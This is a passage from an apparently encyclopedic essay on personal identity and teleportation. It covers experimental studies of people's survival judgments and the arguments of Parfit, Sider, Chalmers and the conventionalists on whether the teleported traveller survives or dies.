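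The first story has no such reunion, and some participants may have answered the questions about it inconsistently. Of the 50 participants, 35 said that Derek hugged both women, but only 28 ticked both Venus and Mars when asked where he was. So at least seven people said he hugged someone on a planet where they did not place him. Some of them may have missed the instruction to tick every answer that applied.

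Woike, Collard and Hood (2020), in *Putting your money where your self is*, came closer to Williams's original conflict by making the two successors different. In their story, a hyperspace accident splits the traveller into two people. One might inherit his body and friends and the other his memories, personality and possessions, with a random stranger's attributes filling the gaps. Across two studies, 1,525 participants divided compensation money between the successors or settled their claims to an inheritance, and said who the original person had become. Most went mainly by memory and personality but gave the body some weight. Yet many identified the original with both successors. They may have meant that part of him was in each, but they can hardly have meant that both were exactly like him.

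De Freitas and Rips (2024), in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, doubt that such answers reveal what people think. In one of their experiments, scientists make a perfect copy of the participant and leave the original alive. When the story did not describe the copy's experience, 87% said the original was "you" and only 13% said "both". The case is much like Parfit's Branch-Line Case, and most participants agreed with his narrator. So "both" seems to be popular mainly when neither successor has a better claim to be "you".

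De Freitas and Rips also gave two groups of people a version of Derek's story. In one group, 62% said that both of the figures who arrived were Derek. In the other group's version, the two figures go home to Derek's wife that evening, and 57% said that both could get into bed with her. If "both" were just a loose way of saying that the two men look alike, far fewer people should have given that answer to the practical question. In a further experiment, 103 participants imagined being in two houses at once, and only 26% said that they had felt like two consciousnesses. The researchers take this as evidence that people do not truly represent one person as two. But failing to picture something is weak evidence of not believing it, since people can believe in a fourth dimension without being able to picture one, as the researchers point out.

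### Choosing which patient lives

Participants' answers about survival have no consequences for them, so it would help to know whether they act on those answers. Everett and colleagues asked 290 people to think of someone close to them and imagine a mad scientist swapping that person's brain with a stranger's. Depending on the version, the two patients are psychologically unchanged, have lost all their memories, or have lost their moral consciences. Participants said which patient was their loved one. They then learned that both patients had fallen ill and that there was only enough medicine for one, so the other would die.

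| Change in the patients | Loved one's brain is the loved one | Would save that patient | Neither is the loved one | Would save neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 81% | 18% | 7% |
| Lost memories | 63% | 86% | 32% | 5% |
| Lost conscience | 51% | 67% | 40% | 23% |

Fewer than one in ten said their loved one was the patient with the old body and a stranger's brain. Williams expected this reaction to his first story. But here the brain moves along with the mind, so someone who accepts Parfit's version of the bodily criterion would give the same answer as most participants.

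People's choices about whom to save did not always match their judgments about identity. After memory loss, 63% said that the patient with their loved one's brain was their loved one, but 86% chose to save that patient. So at least 23% of the group saved someone they had not identified as their loved one. They may have been hedging, or they may have cared about whoever was left even if he was strictly somebody else. We therefore cannot infer from a person's choice to save a patient that they think their loved one has survived.

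In a second study, 288 people chose which patient they would take home and care for. This time the kind of psychological change did not significantly affect judgments of identity, and the researchers could not explain why the earlier effect had disappeared. Most still chose the patient with their loved one's brain, but the majorities were smaller than in the first study, at 76% with no psychological change, 61% after memory loss and 63% after the loss of conscience.

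### Copies, and the missing question about killing

Of these experiments, the closest to the destroy-and-rebuild case was meant only as a comparison. Weaver and Turri gave another 50 people a story in which Derek uses the machine to visit his wife alone, and 86% said that it was Derek who hugged her. This is a far larger majority for survival than philosophers have ever given. But participants were told only that the house on Earth is empty and that the machine has "perfectly reconstituted" the information in physical form. The story doesn't mention that the scanner destroys Derek's body or that the machine on Venus uses new matter, so participants could easily have imagined that his own body made the trip.

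In one of De Freitas and Rips's scenarios, scientists copy the participant and then kill the original before the copy wakes up. Only 11% said that the copy was "you", and 13% said "both". The other 76% chose "the original", who was dead, or "neither". Most of them presumably thought that they had died. The gap between 86% and 24% is large, but we cannot attribute all of it to framing, because the events also differ. The copy already exists when the original dies, so the process briefly branches, which many philosophers think is relevant to survival.

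Framing better explains another of their results. Some participants read a description of waking up as the copy, which said that it "feels just like you" and that they seemed to have switched bodies. Across the versions with a living and a dead original, this raised the share who chose the copy from 6% to 33%. When the original had been killed, 61% of those who read the full description chose "copy" or "both", compared with 24% of those who had not read it. A perfect copy would wake up feeling this way anyway, so the description added almost nothing to the facts. But it was worded as though participants were the copy, which may have led some of them to answer that way. Judgments about copies therefore seem much easier to sway than judgments about brain operations, which hardly changed when Latham and colleagues replaced the doctors or interrupted the stream of consciousness.

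In one experiment, after 56 participants had identified with the copy of a dead original, De Freitas and Rips told them that the scientists had brought the original back to life. Nineteen stuck with the copy, 23 changed to "both", 13 changed to the original and one chose "neither". The 13 who switched to the original were not necessarily inconsistent, even though nothing had happened to the copy. They may have believed that a copy can be you only if there is no better candidate. The philosopher Robert Nozick defended a principle of this kind in 1981, arguing that a person continues as his closest successor, provided that it is close enough.

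Participants in these experiments were never asked whether a killing had occurred. De Freitas and Rips told theirs that the scientists killed "the original you", so they did not have to judge this for themselves. In Everett and colleagues' dilemma, one patient dies because there is no medicine left for him, and many people think that letting someone die is different from killing him. A participant who thought Derek had reached Venus safely might still have hesitated if asked whether the machine had killed the man who stepped into it on Earth.

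## Parfit and Sider on why there may be no fact of the matter

There may be no right answer to questions about survival in cases of copying and transplants, even though experimenters can find out which answers people give. Parfit argued that some cases have no right answer, and the metaphysician Theodore Sider argued that there is none whenever the bodily and psychological criteria disagree. If either argument extends to the teleporter, it supports the vague reading. Parfit also made a separate and more famous claim, that whether the traveller survives matters much less than people think.

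### The Combined Spectrum

Parfit's Combined Spectrum is a long series of possible operations. In the first, the surgeons do nothing, and the person who wakes up is you. In the second, they replace a few of your cells with slightly different ones. The patient loses a few of your memories, gains a few that fit the life of the film star Greta Garbo, and enjoys acting, which you never did. Each later operation replaces a few more cells and makes the patient a little more like Garbo. In the last, the surgeons destroy your body and build a replica of Garbo, as she was at thirty, out of new matter.

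The patient in the first case is clearly you, and the woman in the last case isn't, since nothing connects her with you in body or mind. If every case in between has an answer, there must be two neighbouring operations such that you survive one and the other kills you, though they differ by only a few cells and one psychological change. Parfit finds this hard to believe, because the difference between life and death seems too deep to depend on anything so small. No one could discover where the line was, either. The surgeons could perform any operation in the row and ask the patient who he was. At some point patients would start to deny being you, but there is no reason to think that this is exactly where you stop surviving.

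Parfit combines psychological and physical changes because, with either kind alone, you could avoid a sharp line by saying that you survive in every case. If the surgeons alter only your psychology, until you have Napoleon's memories and character, you could say that you survive every operation, though the last ones leave you badly deluded. In the Physical Spectrum, they instead replace your cells with exact duplicates, 1% in one case, 50% in another, and all of them in the last, which is the teleporter case. You could again say that you survive throughout, this time because your mind does, and Parfit thinks that most people would find this the least implausible option. (Philosophers may be less willing to say this than he supposed, since only about a third of them later said that you survive teleportation.) But nobody can say this about the Combined Spectrum, because nobody thinks that you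 survive as Garbo.

The argument resembles an ancient puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, yet removing grains one by one eventually leaves a single grain, which is not a heap. People do not conclude that there is a hidden fact about whether sixteen grains are enough. If they need an answer, they can decide to call ten or more grains a heap without discovering anything. Parfit concludes that a person's survival can be like this too.

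A believer in souls can resist the conclusion that there may be no fact of the matter. Parfit thinks that if your memories and character depended on a soul that was either present or absent, the operations would not go as he describes. Patients would stay entirely themselves as surgeons replaced more and more of the brain, until the old mind vanished all at once at a point the surgeons could identify. But everything we know suggests that memory and character depend on the brain and can survive in part. Someone could still believe in a soul that has no detectable effects, but it could then come and go without anyone noticing, including its owner. In *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*, Parfit (1999) still held that only some ultimate and simple substance of this sort could guarantee an answer in every case.

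### Questions with nothing behind them

Parfit calls a question empty when its possible answers are different descriptions of one course of events. For example, someone who replaces half the components of his audio system may ask whether he still has the same system. He already knows which parts are new, so an answer could only teach him how people use the word "same". Parfit does not think that every hard question is empty. Suppose that an unfamiliar creature wriggles after an injury, and that scientists know all about its behaviour and nervous system. Parfit insists that there are still two real possibilities, that it is in pain and that it feels nothing.

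A question can be empty and still have an answer. Parfit thinks that in the middle of the spectrum, the question whether the patient is you is empty and also has no answer. On his view, it is neither true nor false there that the patient is you, and someone who knew all about the cells and the psychological connections would know everything that happens. He thinks questions about identity are also empty in ordinary cases, where they do have answers. It is true that you are the person who went to bed in your house last night, but on his view this is not a fact in addition to the facts about your brain and mind. Similarly, it may be true that the trees on a hill form a copse, but someone who already knew about the trees would learn only that we call them a copse.

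Parfit is more confident that the teleporter question is empty than that it has no answer. In *Reasons and Persons*, he writes that we could call the man on Mars the traveller or a mere replica, and that we should not treat these as competing hypotheses about what will happen. But he allows that there may be a good argument for calling him a replica. In that case, he says, his remarks apply to the middle of the Physical Spectrum rather than to its far end. By *Persons, bodies, and human beings* (2007), he seems to have held the broader view that identity is indeterminate wherever bodily and psychological continuity diverge. On the earlier, more cautious view, a philosopher could consistently agree with Parfit that the question is empty and still answer "death" in a survey.

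Parfit admits that this is hard to believe about oneself. If the patient who wakes up tomorrow will be in agony, it seems that either you will feel it or you won't. He suspects that many people who deny having souls still react as though they had them, just as people can go on fearing something they know is harmless. This might explain why people are convinced that there must be an answer, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, since they would be just as convinced if there were an answer. Parfit's argument that they are wrong rests on the spectrum.

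### Why the teleporter is not a halfway case

An operation in the middle of the Combined Spectrum is hard for everyone to judge. A supporter of the bodily criterion has to say how much of the brain must last, and may not know whether a patient survives if surgeons replace half of it at once. A supporter of the psychological criterion has the same trouble with a patient who keeps half of his memories. Teleportation is a clear case for both, because the traveller fails the bodily criterion completely and, if any reliable cause of psychological continuity will do, satisfies the psychological criterion completely.

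The Combined Spectrum therefore can't show by itself that the teleporter question has no answer. A defender of the bodily criterion can accept everything Parfit says about the middle cases but hold that the traveller is far from the middle and clearly dies. A defender of the psychological criterion can likewise hold that the traveller is far from the middle and clearly survives. Midnight is clearly night, even though there is no exact moment when day becomes night. To support the vague reading of the teleporter, one has to show that nothing settles which criterion our words follow.

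The philosopher Hartry Field described this kind of problem with Newton's word "mass", which Newton used for what later physicists distinguished as rest mass and relativistic mass. At everyday speeds the two quantities are almost equal, so nothing in the way Newton used the word decided between them. Near the speed of light they are far apart, so if someone asked for the mass of a very fast particle in Newton's sense, there would be two precise answers and no reason to choose either. Sider (2001), in *Criteria of personal identity and the limits of conceptual analysis*, compares the indeterminacy he finds in talk about persons to Field's idea, and says that this indeterminacy is not exactly vagueness or ambiguity. In the teleporter case, though, it means that nothing settles whether the traveller dies, which is also the defining feature of the vague reading.

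### Parfit's claim that identity is not what matters

Whether the traveller survives is a separate question from whether he has reason to care. According to Parfit, what matters is psychological connectedness and continuity, whatever causes them. The traveller keeps all of both, so the trip is about as good for him as ordinary survival, though it does not follow that he survives.

Sider (2000), in *Recent Work on Identity Over Time*, presents one of Parfit's arguments for this with himself as the example. Suppose Ted divides into two people, Ed and Fred, who have equally good claims to be him. He can't be both, because Ed would then be Fred. He can't be only one, because neither has the better claim. So he seems to be neither, and therefore no longer exists. Yet few people would fear division as they fear death. If Ted would have everything worth having when only Ed wakes up, it is hard to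 see how Fred's waking up too could take that away.

Some philosophers reply that division is as bad as death. Others say that Ted survives. On David Lewis's account, for example, Ed and Fred were two people all along who shared a body until the operation. Mark Johnston thinks that Parfit may be right about division, but that division is too far from ordinary life to show that identity doesn't matter in ordinary cases. According to Andrea Sauchelli's introduction to Parfit's work, Susan Wolf objects that division would ruin exclusive relationships such as marriage. Parfit answers that you can have reason to care about a future as your own even if it is undesirable. Wolf's worry doesn't arise for the ordinary teleporter, because only one person arrives.

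Parfit's other argument, which does not depend on division, is that if one fact just consists in certain others, only those other facts can matter in themselves. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, he imagines that he is partly paralysed and that surgeons could graft his head onto the healthy body of his identical twin, whose brain is dying. On the view that a person is simply his body, Parfit would die and his brother would wake up with a false belief about who he was. But on that view, Parfit's ceasing to exist would consist only in his getting a new body from the neck down. Nobody minds getting a new heart or new kidneys in itself, so Parfit thinks it can't matter greatly whether the patient would be him.

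Johnston reverses this reasoning by arguing that even if facts about hearts and limbs do not matter in themselves, they may matter because they make up the fact that someone is alive. He adds that if the world is wholly physical, all facts consist in facts about particles. No fact about a particle matters in itself, so Parfit's reasoning would imply that nothing matters. Parfit replies that he meant a closer relation between facts. Someone who knew all about a patient's brain and psychological connections could work out whether the patient had survived just by understanding the word "person". Nobody could work this out in the same way from the movements of particles.

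This answers the point about particles, but Parfit's reasoning is still less persuasive for the teleporter than for the graft. A new torso seems trivial once we stop thinking of it as someone's death. It is harder to see the destruction of a man's whole brain as trivial, because many people think his survival depends on it. Parfit can reply that the brain matters only because it supports a mental life, and that the machine on Mars supplies a new brain that does the same. This reply is plausible to someone who already cares only about the mental life.

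Parfit applies the same reasoning to killing. Some people ask doctors to stop their hearts if brain damage leaves them permanently unconscious. An opponent might say that such patients are still alive, so stopping their hearts would be killing them, and that killing is wrong except in self-defence. Parfit would instead ask whether it is good for anyone that the heart keeps beating. He thinks many people care whether the word "kill" applies when they should look at the facts that make it apply.

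### Sider's argument

Parfit's spectra turn on small differences, but Sider's argument works even where each criterion gives a clear verdict. He concludes that there is no fact of the matter whether the bodily or the psychological criterion is correct. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. Talk about persons lasting through time has two candidate meanings, one for each criterion.
2. The way we use such talk does not fit either candidate better than the other.
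3. Neither candidate marks a more natural division in the world.
4. No other candidate does as well on fit and naturalness together.
5. Fit with use and naturalness determine what we mean.
6. Therefore nothing settles which candidate we mean, and there is no fact of the matter which criterion is correct.

The account of meaning in the fifth step explains how words can mean something definite even when people misuse them. Suppose a community has never learned to tell gold from fool's gold and calls both "gold". Their word still plausibly means gold, particularly if they rarely come across the other mineral, because gold is a real kind in nature and fits most of what they say. Sider adopts this account partly in response to Hilary Putnam, who argued that use alone leaves many ways of matching words to things that would make everything we say true. Dropping naturalness from the account would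 therefore make indeterminacy more common, so it would not help anyone who wants the teleporter question to have an answer.

The first step depends on what there is for the word "person" to refer to. Sider thinks that objects extend through time as roads extend through space, with different parts at different times. Many philosophers who share this picture also accept that any collection of such parts makes up an object, however strange. One object then consists of the traveller's life on Earth and ends in the cubicle, and another consists of that life together with the life of the man on Mars. Another object follows a person's body in North America and his mind on other continents, though nobody would call it a person. People who disagree about the teleporter could agree that all these objects exist and still dispute which of them "the traveller" refers to.

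In Sider's own version, "person" refers to a momentary stage, and the dispute is about which later stages make it true to say that this person "will" do something. Philosophers who reject parts in time can reach a similar result if they allow two things to be in the same place at once. A common example is a clay statue and the lump of clay it is made of, because squashing the clay destroys the statue but not the lump.

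### Does usage favour either side?

Sider's evidence that usage fits both candidates comes partly from everyday speech. At a funeral, people say that Grandpa is gone, but they also say that he is there in the casket. If pressed to choose, they tend to say that in a sense it is Grandpa and in a sense it isn't. People also say that a man brainwashed by a cult is no longer the same person. A philosopher can get students to take this back by asking whether the man was never a boy, but Sider suspects that the question only pushes them into the bodily way of talking. He also relies on Williams's two stories, which can draw the same reader first to one criterion and then to the other.

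The funeral is weaker evidence than it looks. Parfit's version of the bodily criterion requires a living brain, so a corpse is not Grandpa on either criterion, and the mourners all agree that Grandpa has died. Their way of talking may show that a name can refer to different things after someone's death, but it does not show any uncertainty about what "death" means. Williams's stories are more relevant because people disagree about whether the person in them still exists.

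In experiments on versions of those stories, Latham and colleagues found that most people expected to survive whether the procedure preserved their memories or erased them. This suggests another problem, since we may use "survive" to mean that either the mind or the body carries on. If so, the traveller definitely survives, and the fourth step of Sider's argument is false. Sider rejects this possibility because he thinks an either-or meaning is slightly less natural than a simple one and fits only some of our reactions. After reading Williams's story about pain, he feels that he would stay with his body and also that he would *not* be the person who received his memories.

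De Freitas and Rips's participants seem to share this second reaction, since most of them did not identify with a copy while the original was still alive. A defender of the either-or meaning could reply, as Nozick might, that the original was the better candidate. This reply is harder to apply when the scientists killed the original before the copy woke up, and most participants still did not identify with the copy. But the original and the copy briefly existed together in that case too, so the results do not settle the matter for the ordinary teleporter.

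It is also doubtful that divided reactions show that usage is undecided. People can disagree about a long sum even though the meaning of "plus" is settled, because they can make mistakes in applying it. Some of our reactions to the teleporter may be similar mistakes. Sider would reply that mistakes in arithmetic disappear when people check their work, whereas the main puzzle cases about persons and the intuitions on each side have not changed in hundreds of years. He holds this view tentatively, since a new thought experiment might favour one criterion, or a new distinction might show that some of the intuitions were about something else.

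Sider's evidence also concerns people who are each drawn to both views, whereas the PhilPapers surveys mostly found philosophers who favored one. If each group uses "death" consistently, its members may mean something definite by the word, and the two groups may simply mean different things. Sider can infer a single indeterminate meaning from a split between people only if they share a language whose meanings depend on how everybody speaks.

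### Does nature favour either side?

A tie in usage would not matter if one candidate were much more natural than the other, as gold is more natural than "gold or fool's gold". Sider believes that only physics describes perfectly natural kinds, and that other kinds are more natural the more simply they can be defined in physical terms. He thinks bodily and psychological continuity are equally natural by this measure, and that denying this would be like calling Victorian houses a more natural kind than Tudor ones.

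Sider offers little support for the comparison, which may be the weakest step in his argument. Houses are human inventions, but organisms grow, repair themselves and resist decay whether or not anyone classifies them. A supporter of the bodily criterion could say that an organism's life is a single natural process, whereas "psychological continuity with any reliable cause" groups a working brain with a radio transmission. A supporter of the psychological criterion could answer that minds are also a natural kind, and that it is arbitrary to care which atoms make up a brain when ordinary life replaces so many of them. Both replies are reasonable, but Sider's conclusion requires them to be about equally strong.

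Parfit concedes that scientific discoveries could settle some questions about identity. If biologists see an unknown animal change shape, they may have to learn how its species develops before they can say whether it has grown or reproduced. The same could be true of persons if they are human beings and human beings are a natural kind. But Parfit denies that facts about natural development could help with artificial procedures like the ones in his examples, which seems too quick. Chemists can tell that gold made in a particle accelerator is gold because they know what gold is. If biologists knew what it takes for an organism to continue to exist, they might likewise be able to tell whether one had survived an artificial procedure.

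Sider does not think that every stalemate shows that there is no fact of the matter. Cosmologists might never find out whether the universe will collapse in a "big crunch", but there is still a fact about whether it will, because that distinction exists in nature itself. He suspects that ethics also differs from personal identity, because new cases and distinctions still change people's minds about ethics. Further argument may therefore show that one ethical theory fits our usage better.

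### Replies from realists and animalists

A realist about personal identity can reject the first step of Sider's argument. If objects do not have parts at different times, and two things can never be in the same place at once, then there is only one person-shaped thing in the cubicle. Someone could point to it and ask how long it will last, and there would be nothing else the question could be about. Sider calls this view "chaste endurantism" and accepts that the question could then have an answer. Belief in souls would also allow for an answer if the soul were the only thing that "person" could reasonably refer to. In either case the answer would depend on the nature of that one thing, not on how we use words.

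Sider thinks there must be a fact of the matter about which of these theories is true, and he explains why with a world that contains only two electrons. Someone who believes that only things without parts exist will say that there are two objects. A chaste endurantist who thinks that any two things make up a third will say three. Sider himself will say infinitely many, since each electron has parts at different times. He argues that they all mean the same thing by "there is", so their claims are incompatible and can't all be right. He therefore concludes that anyone who is sure that the teleporter question has no answer must also be fairly sure that chaste endurantism is false and that there are no souls.

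Animalists, who hold that each of us is a human organism, raise a different objection, which Sider's survey attributes to Peter van Inwagen and Eric Olson. Suppose that the traveller is a person who will go to Mars and that his body is an organism that will not. The person and the organism are then two things, but in the cubicle they are made of the same atoms in the same arrangement. If the physical state of a brain determines what its owner is thinking, both are worrying about the trip, so there are two thinkers where there seemed to be one. Each thinks that it is a person, and one of them is wrong. Animalists avoid this problem by saying that there is only the organism, which the scanner destroys.

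Sider's metaphysics provides an answer to the animalist's complaint. Two roads can share a single stretch of tarmac, and the person and the organism can share their present part in the same way. There is one brain in the cubicle and one episode of worrying, which belongs to two longer-lasting objects. Philosophers who think two things can occupy the same place without sharing temporal parts cannot give this answer, so the complaint is more serious for them. The case for indeterminacy is therefore strongest on Sider's view of time, which many philosophers reject.

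### "He survives or he dies"

But if nothing settles which criterion we mean, we need a way to avoid concluding that the traveller neither survives nor dies, which would make logic break down. Supervaluation is a standard way to do this. It uses sharpenings, which are ways of making a vague word precise that respect all its clear uses. For example, we could sharpen "bald" by choosing different numbers of hairs as the cutoff, but a man with no hair must count as bald on every sharpening. A sentence is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither.

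For simplicity, this section uses only two sharpenings of "survives". On the bodily sharpening, someone survives if and only if enough of his living brain does. On the psychological sharpening, he survives if and only if exactly one person inherits his memories, character and intentions through some reliable cause. "Dies" here means "dies for good", so on either sharpening the traveller dies if and only if he does not survive. "Killing" here simply means causing death.

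| Sentence about the traveller | Bodily sharpening | Psychological sharpening | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| He survives | False | True | Neither |
| He dies | True | False | Neither |
| He survives or he dies | True | True | True |
| He survives and he dies | False | False | False |
| If he dies, the scanner's operator kills him | True | True | True |

"He survives or he dies" is true, though neither "he survives" nor "he dies" is true on its own. When we make related words precise, we have to use the same criterion for each. If we applied the psychological criterion to "survives" and the bodily criterion to "dies", we would get the absurd result that the traveller does both.

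This may explain some of the resistance to Parfit's view. People insist that either they will feel tomorrow's pain or they won't, and on this account they are right. They are wrong only if they infer that one of the two answers must be true. The example does not prove that the vague reading is correct, though, because a member of either camp could object that the other camp's sharpening gets a clear case wrong and so is not a proper sharpening.

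The method also has an awkward consequence for the Combined Spectrum. If there are a hundred operations, one sharpening might put the last one you survive at number 40 and another might put it at number 60. "There is a last operation that you survive" is then true on both, but we could not truly call any particular operation the last. Parfit found it incredible that there should be a sharp line, yet on supervaluation it is true to say that there is one. Defenders of supervaluation reply that the sentence is harmless because no particular line makes it true. Some critics think this shows that "there is" no longer means what it should. They can give up supervaluation, but to deny that there is a last operation you survive, they will probably have to give up some ordinary logic too.

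### Whether the vagueness is in words, the world or our knowledge

Parfit and Sider both locate the indeterminacy in language. On this kind of semantic theory, the world itself is determinate, including the traveller's cells and thoughts, but we have never given "death" a meaning precise enough to cover his case. Those who say he dies and those who say he survives therefore make the same sort of mistake, because each side asserts something that is neither true nor false. We could end the dispute by agreeing on a more precise meaning, but we would learn nothing about teleporters by doing so.

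On a metaphysical theory, the indeterminacy is in the world itself, so even people with a perfectly precise language would find no fact about whether the man on Mars is the traveller. The philosopher Gareth Evans published a famous argument against vague identity of this kind in 1978. Applied to the teleporter, the argument begins by assuming that it is indeterminate whether the traveller is the man on Mars. The man on Mars then has the property that it is indeterminate whether the traveller is him. The traveller lacks this property, because it is determinate that the traveller is himself. If one thing has a property that another lacks, they are two things. So the traveller is not the man on Mars, and the assumption that the matter was indeterminate has led to the definite conclusion that the traveller died.

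A semantic theorist can avoid this conclusion because, if "the traveller" does not clearly refer to one object rather than another, no single object definitely has or lacks the property. A metaphysical theorist cannot say this and has to reject some other step, perhaps by denying that being indeterminately identical to someone is a genuine property. Parfit mentions an argument that indeterminate identity is incoherent, but believes others have answered it. He thinks that even if the argument were sound, we would only have to draw an arbitrary line through the unclear cases, and it would be irrational to dread an operation just beyond the line while welcoming one just before it.

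On the epistemic theory, a vague word already has a sharp boundary, but we do not know where it is. Timothy Williamson, the theory's best-known defender, argues that the meaning of a vague word depends on the whole pattern of its use, in a way too complicated for anyone to trace. A slightly different pattern would have put the boundary elsewhere without anyone noticing. A person who guessed correctly about a borderline case would therefore be right only by luck.

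This theory fits Sider's account of meaning better than one might expect. He needs the two criteria to tie on fit and naturalness, and an exact tie would be a surprising coincidence. An epistemic theorist could say that one criterion is slightly ahead and is therefore what we mean. Sider anticipates this and suggests that meaning may come in degrees, so that a word would still be partly indeterminate if one candidate were only very slightly ahead. If he is wrong about that, only one camp is right about the teleporter. The vague reading then becomes a form of the error reading, though nobody is to blame for the mistake, because no available evidence or argument would have shown which side was right.

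The epistemic theory is stranger here than it is for baldness. A small change in how people use "bald" might reclassify a few men with thinning hair, but a similar change for "death" could reclassify every teleporter trip as fatal, though nothing about the trips had changed. An epistemic theorist can reply that the change would affect only the word's meaning, not the travellers. But this reply comes close to Parfit's view that the question is empty. There would be a hidden fact about whether the traveller dies, unlike a hidden fact about where his soul goes. If he learned it in the cubicle, he would find out which word was correct and nothing more about what was going to happen to him.

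## Views on which both sides are right

A philosopher who thinks that no hidden fact is at stake can still say that both camps are right, the one that says the traveller survives and the one that says the traveller dies, rather than that nothing settles the question. On this view, either the two camps use the word "die" for different concepts, or they share a concept and whether it applies depends partly on attitudes.

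### Forbidding the word "die"

David Chalmers, one of the organisers of the PhilPapers surveys, describes a test for the first possibility in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). The two sides stop using the disputed word and look for a part of their original dispute that they still disagree about. If they can't find one, they were only disagreeing about a word. William James told a story about a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel clinging to the trunk moves round too, keeping its belly towards him and the trunk between them. James's friends argued about whether the man goes round the squirrel. Without the word "round", they would have had nothing to argue about, because they could have agreed that he is first north of the squirrel, then east, south and west, and that he never gets behind its back.

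In the teleporter case we have to avoid "die", "kill", "survive" and "same person", since any of them would bring back the old dispute. Both camps then agree that the scanner destroys a body and that a man on Mars has all the traveller's memories. But if you were about to press the button, they would usually disagree about whether you should expect to find yourself on Mars or to have no further experience. It is hard to believe that this disagreement is only about what English words mean.

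Forbidding the word can also sort people better than the original question did. A philosopher who chose "death" in a survey but believes in a return to life on Mars expects to wake up there, and so would move to the "survival" side. Another may have chosen "survival" only because replication is about as good as surviving, and may not expect to wake up at all. That philosopher would move to the "death" side.

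The question about experience arguably still contains the disputed concept. To expect an experience in the relevant sense seems to mean expecting that *I* will have it, and the two camps may disagree about what "I" covers. (The question "Will you feel the pain?" in the experiments on Williams's stories had the same weakness.) If we also forbid "I" and "you" and ask only whether someone will have the experience of waking up on Mars, everyone says yes. Chalmers allows that some disputes involve concepts too basic to be restated in other terms. A believer in souls will say that this is one of those disputes, while a follower of Parfit will say that the two camps now disagree only about words.

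Even so, a difference in concepts is unlikely to explain the whole split. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller, in *Conativism about Personal Identity*, imagine Martha, who thinks she would survive the teleporter, and Phyllida, who thinks she herself would not. They agree that there are no souls, and they agree about how the machine works and even what "survival" means in English, but they still disagree. Kristie Miller (2024), in *Personal-identity non-cognitivism*, similarly argues that Annie, who is afraid of the machine, would have no reason to be less afraid if linguists proved that "same person" means psychological continuity. By contrast, two colleagues arguing about a "biweekly" meeting could stop as soon as they learned how the organiser used the word.

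### Two communities with the same machine

Some philosophers think that this remaining difference in what people expect and fear helps determine whether they survive teleportation. In *Deciphering Person-identity Conventionalism*, Miller (2009) describes two communities that know all the same facts about teleportation. In one, people look forward to what they will do on arrival, and when a woman steps out on Mars, everyone treats her as the woman who left, who still owns her house and owes her debts. In the other, people about to enter the scanner don't look forward to anything afterwards, and their families mourn them. According to conventionalism, people in the first community survive and people in the second die, although the machine does the same thing to both.

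We usually think that a man dreads tomorrow's visit to the dentist because he will be the patient. Conventionalists reverse this explanation. They hold, roughly, that he will be the patient because he anticipates the patient's pain as his own, plans for the patient's future, and lives among people who will hold the patient responsible for his debts. The name "conventionalism" is a little misleading, because it suggests that these attitudes are as arbitrary as driving on the left. Miller stresses that many of them may be hard-wired and that nobody can change them on a whim. She and Braddon-Mitchell later preferred the name "conativism", from "conative", the philosophical term for states such as desire.

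One argument for the view is that nothing else seems able to settle whether the traveller survives. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller think that the only things that could be relevant are how the traveller and the man on Mars resemble each other, what caused what, and how everyone concerned feels about it. Another argument is that realists must accept that a whole community could be wrong about what to look forward to. If the bodily criterion were correct regardless of anyone's attitudes, everyone in the first community who used the teleporter would die, though they expected to survive. Conventionalists find this incredible, but it is not clear why, since many communities have expected to be reborn after death and most people think that at least some of them were mistaken.

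### Whose attitudes count

Suppose that Phyllida moves to the community of happy travellers and still dreads the machine. On private versions of conventionalism, her own attitudes determine whether she survives using it, so she dies if she does. On public versions, the community's laws and customs determine this, so she survives and her dread is mistaken. A public conventionalist could instead say that the conflict between her attitudes and those conventions makes her case indeterminate.

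The public versions can override what people care about most. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller describe a man who cares only about his mind continuing and wants his organs donated if he loses it. He falls into a vegetative state, and his family visits and reads to him. On the philosopher Marya Schechtman's account, the family's practices and the surrounding institutions can be enough for him to have survived. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller find it hard to accept that his own concerns should count for so little.

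The private versions have trouble with infants. Suppose a sick baby needs one of two treatments. One would preserve its mind but not its body, and the other its body but not its mind. The baby has no settled attitudes about which matters, so on these versions nothing determines which treatment it would survive, and its survival gives the parents no reason to prefer either. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller deal with conflicts between private and public attitudes by distinguishing a sense of "same person" that depends on a person's own attitudes from others that depend on how people treat her. This distinction brings back the idea of several concepts.

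Neither version makes both camps in the PhilPapers surveys fully right. On a public version, philosophers in the same society share one set of customs, so at most one camp there can be right. On a private version, Martha and Phyllida can both be right, but each only about herself. A philosopher who answers "death" in a survey presumably means that anyone would die in the teleporter, which is false on the private version because Martha would survive.

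The relevant attitudes are also hard to know in a society without teleporters. In her 2009 paper, Miller suspects that people already have dispositions that settle the matter, but may be unable to discover them until somebody uses the machine. The first traveller's neighbours won't find out whether they treat her as the woman they knew until she steps out. If Miller is right, survey answers could be a poor guide even to respondents' own attitudes.

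### Changing who survives, or what "I" refers to

Many conventionalists agree with Sider that one object ends in the cubicle and another continues on Mars. In *Conventionalism about Persons and Reflexive Reference*, Longenecker distinguishes two roles that attitudes could play.

Practices might determine what the thinker herself survives. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller once proposed that a person consists partly of practices, as a nation consists of land and political practices. Without the political practices, there is only land. If a person is like this, people with different practices can survive different things.

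Alternatively, people's attitudes might determine only which object their word "I" refers to, and not how long any thinker lasts. Martha's "I" would refer to an object that continues on Mars, and Phyllida's to one that ends in the cubicle. This view would appeal to anyone who believes in so many objects. If every stretch of a life is an object, then one that began on your tenth birthday is sitting in your chair and thinking your thoughts, including "I was once a baby". If its "I" referred to itself, that thought would be false, and it is hard to see how you could know that you are not this mistaken object. But if its beliefs determine what its "I" refers to, then the word refers to the whole person and the thought is true.

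Longenecker worries that this leaves out the thinker. He imagines Priya, who lives among happy travellers. Before her trip, she asks the attendant twice whether she will survive. The first time, she is worried about malfunctions, and the machine's excellent record reassures her. The second time, she wonders whether the person who steps out would be her even if everything worked. The attendant tells her that her family will treat the new arrival as Priya, but this doesn't reassure her. According to Longenecker, attitudes determine what "I" refers to in Priya's first question, but in her second it simply refers to whoever is thinking.

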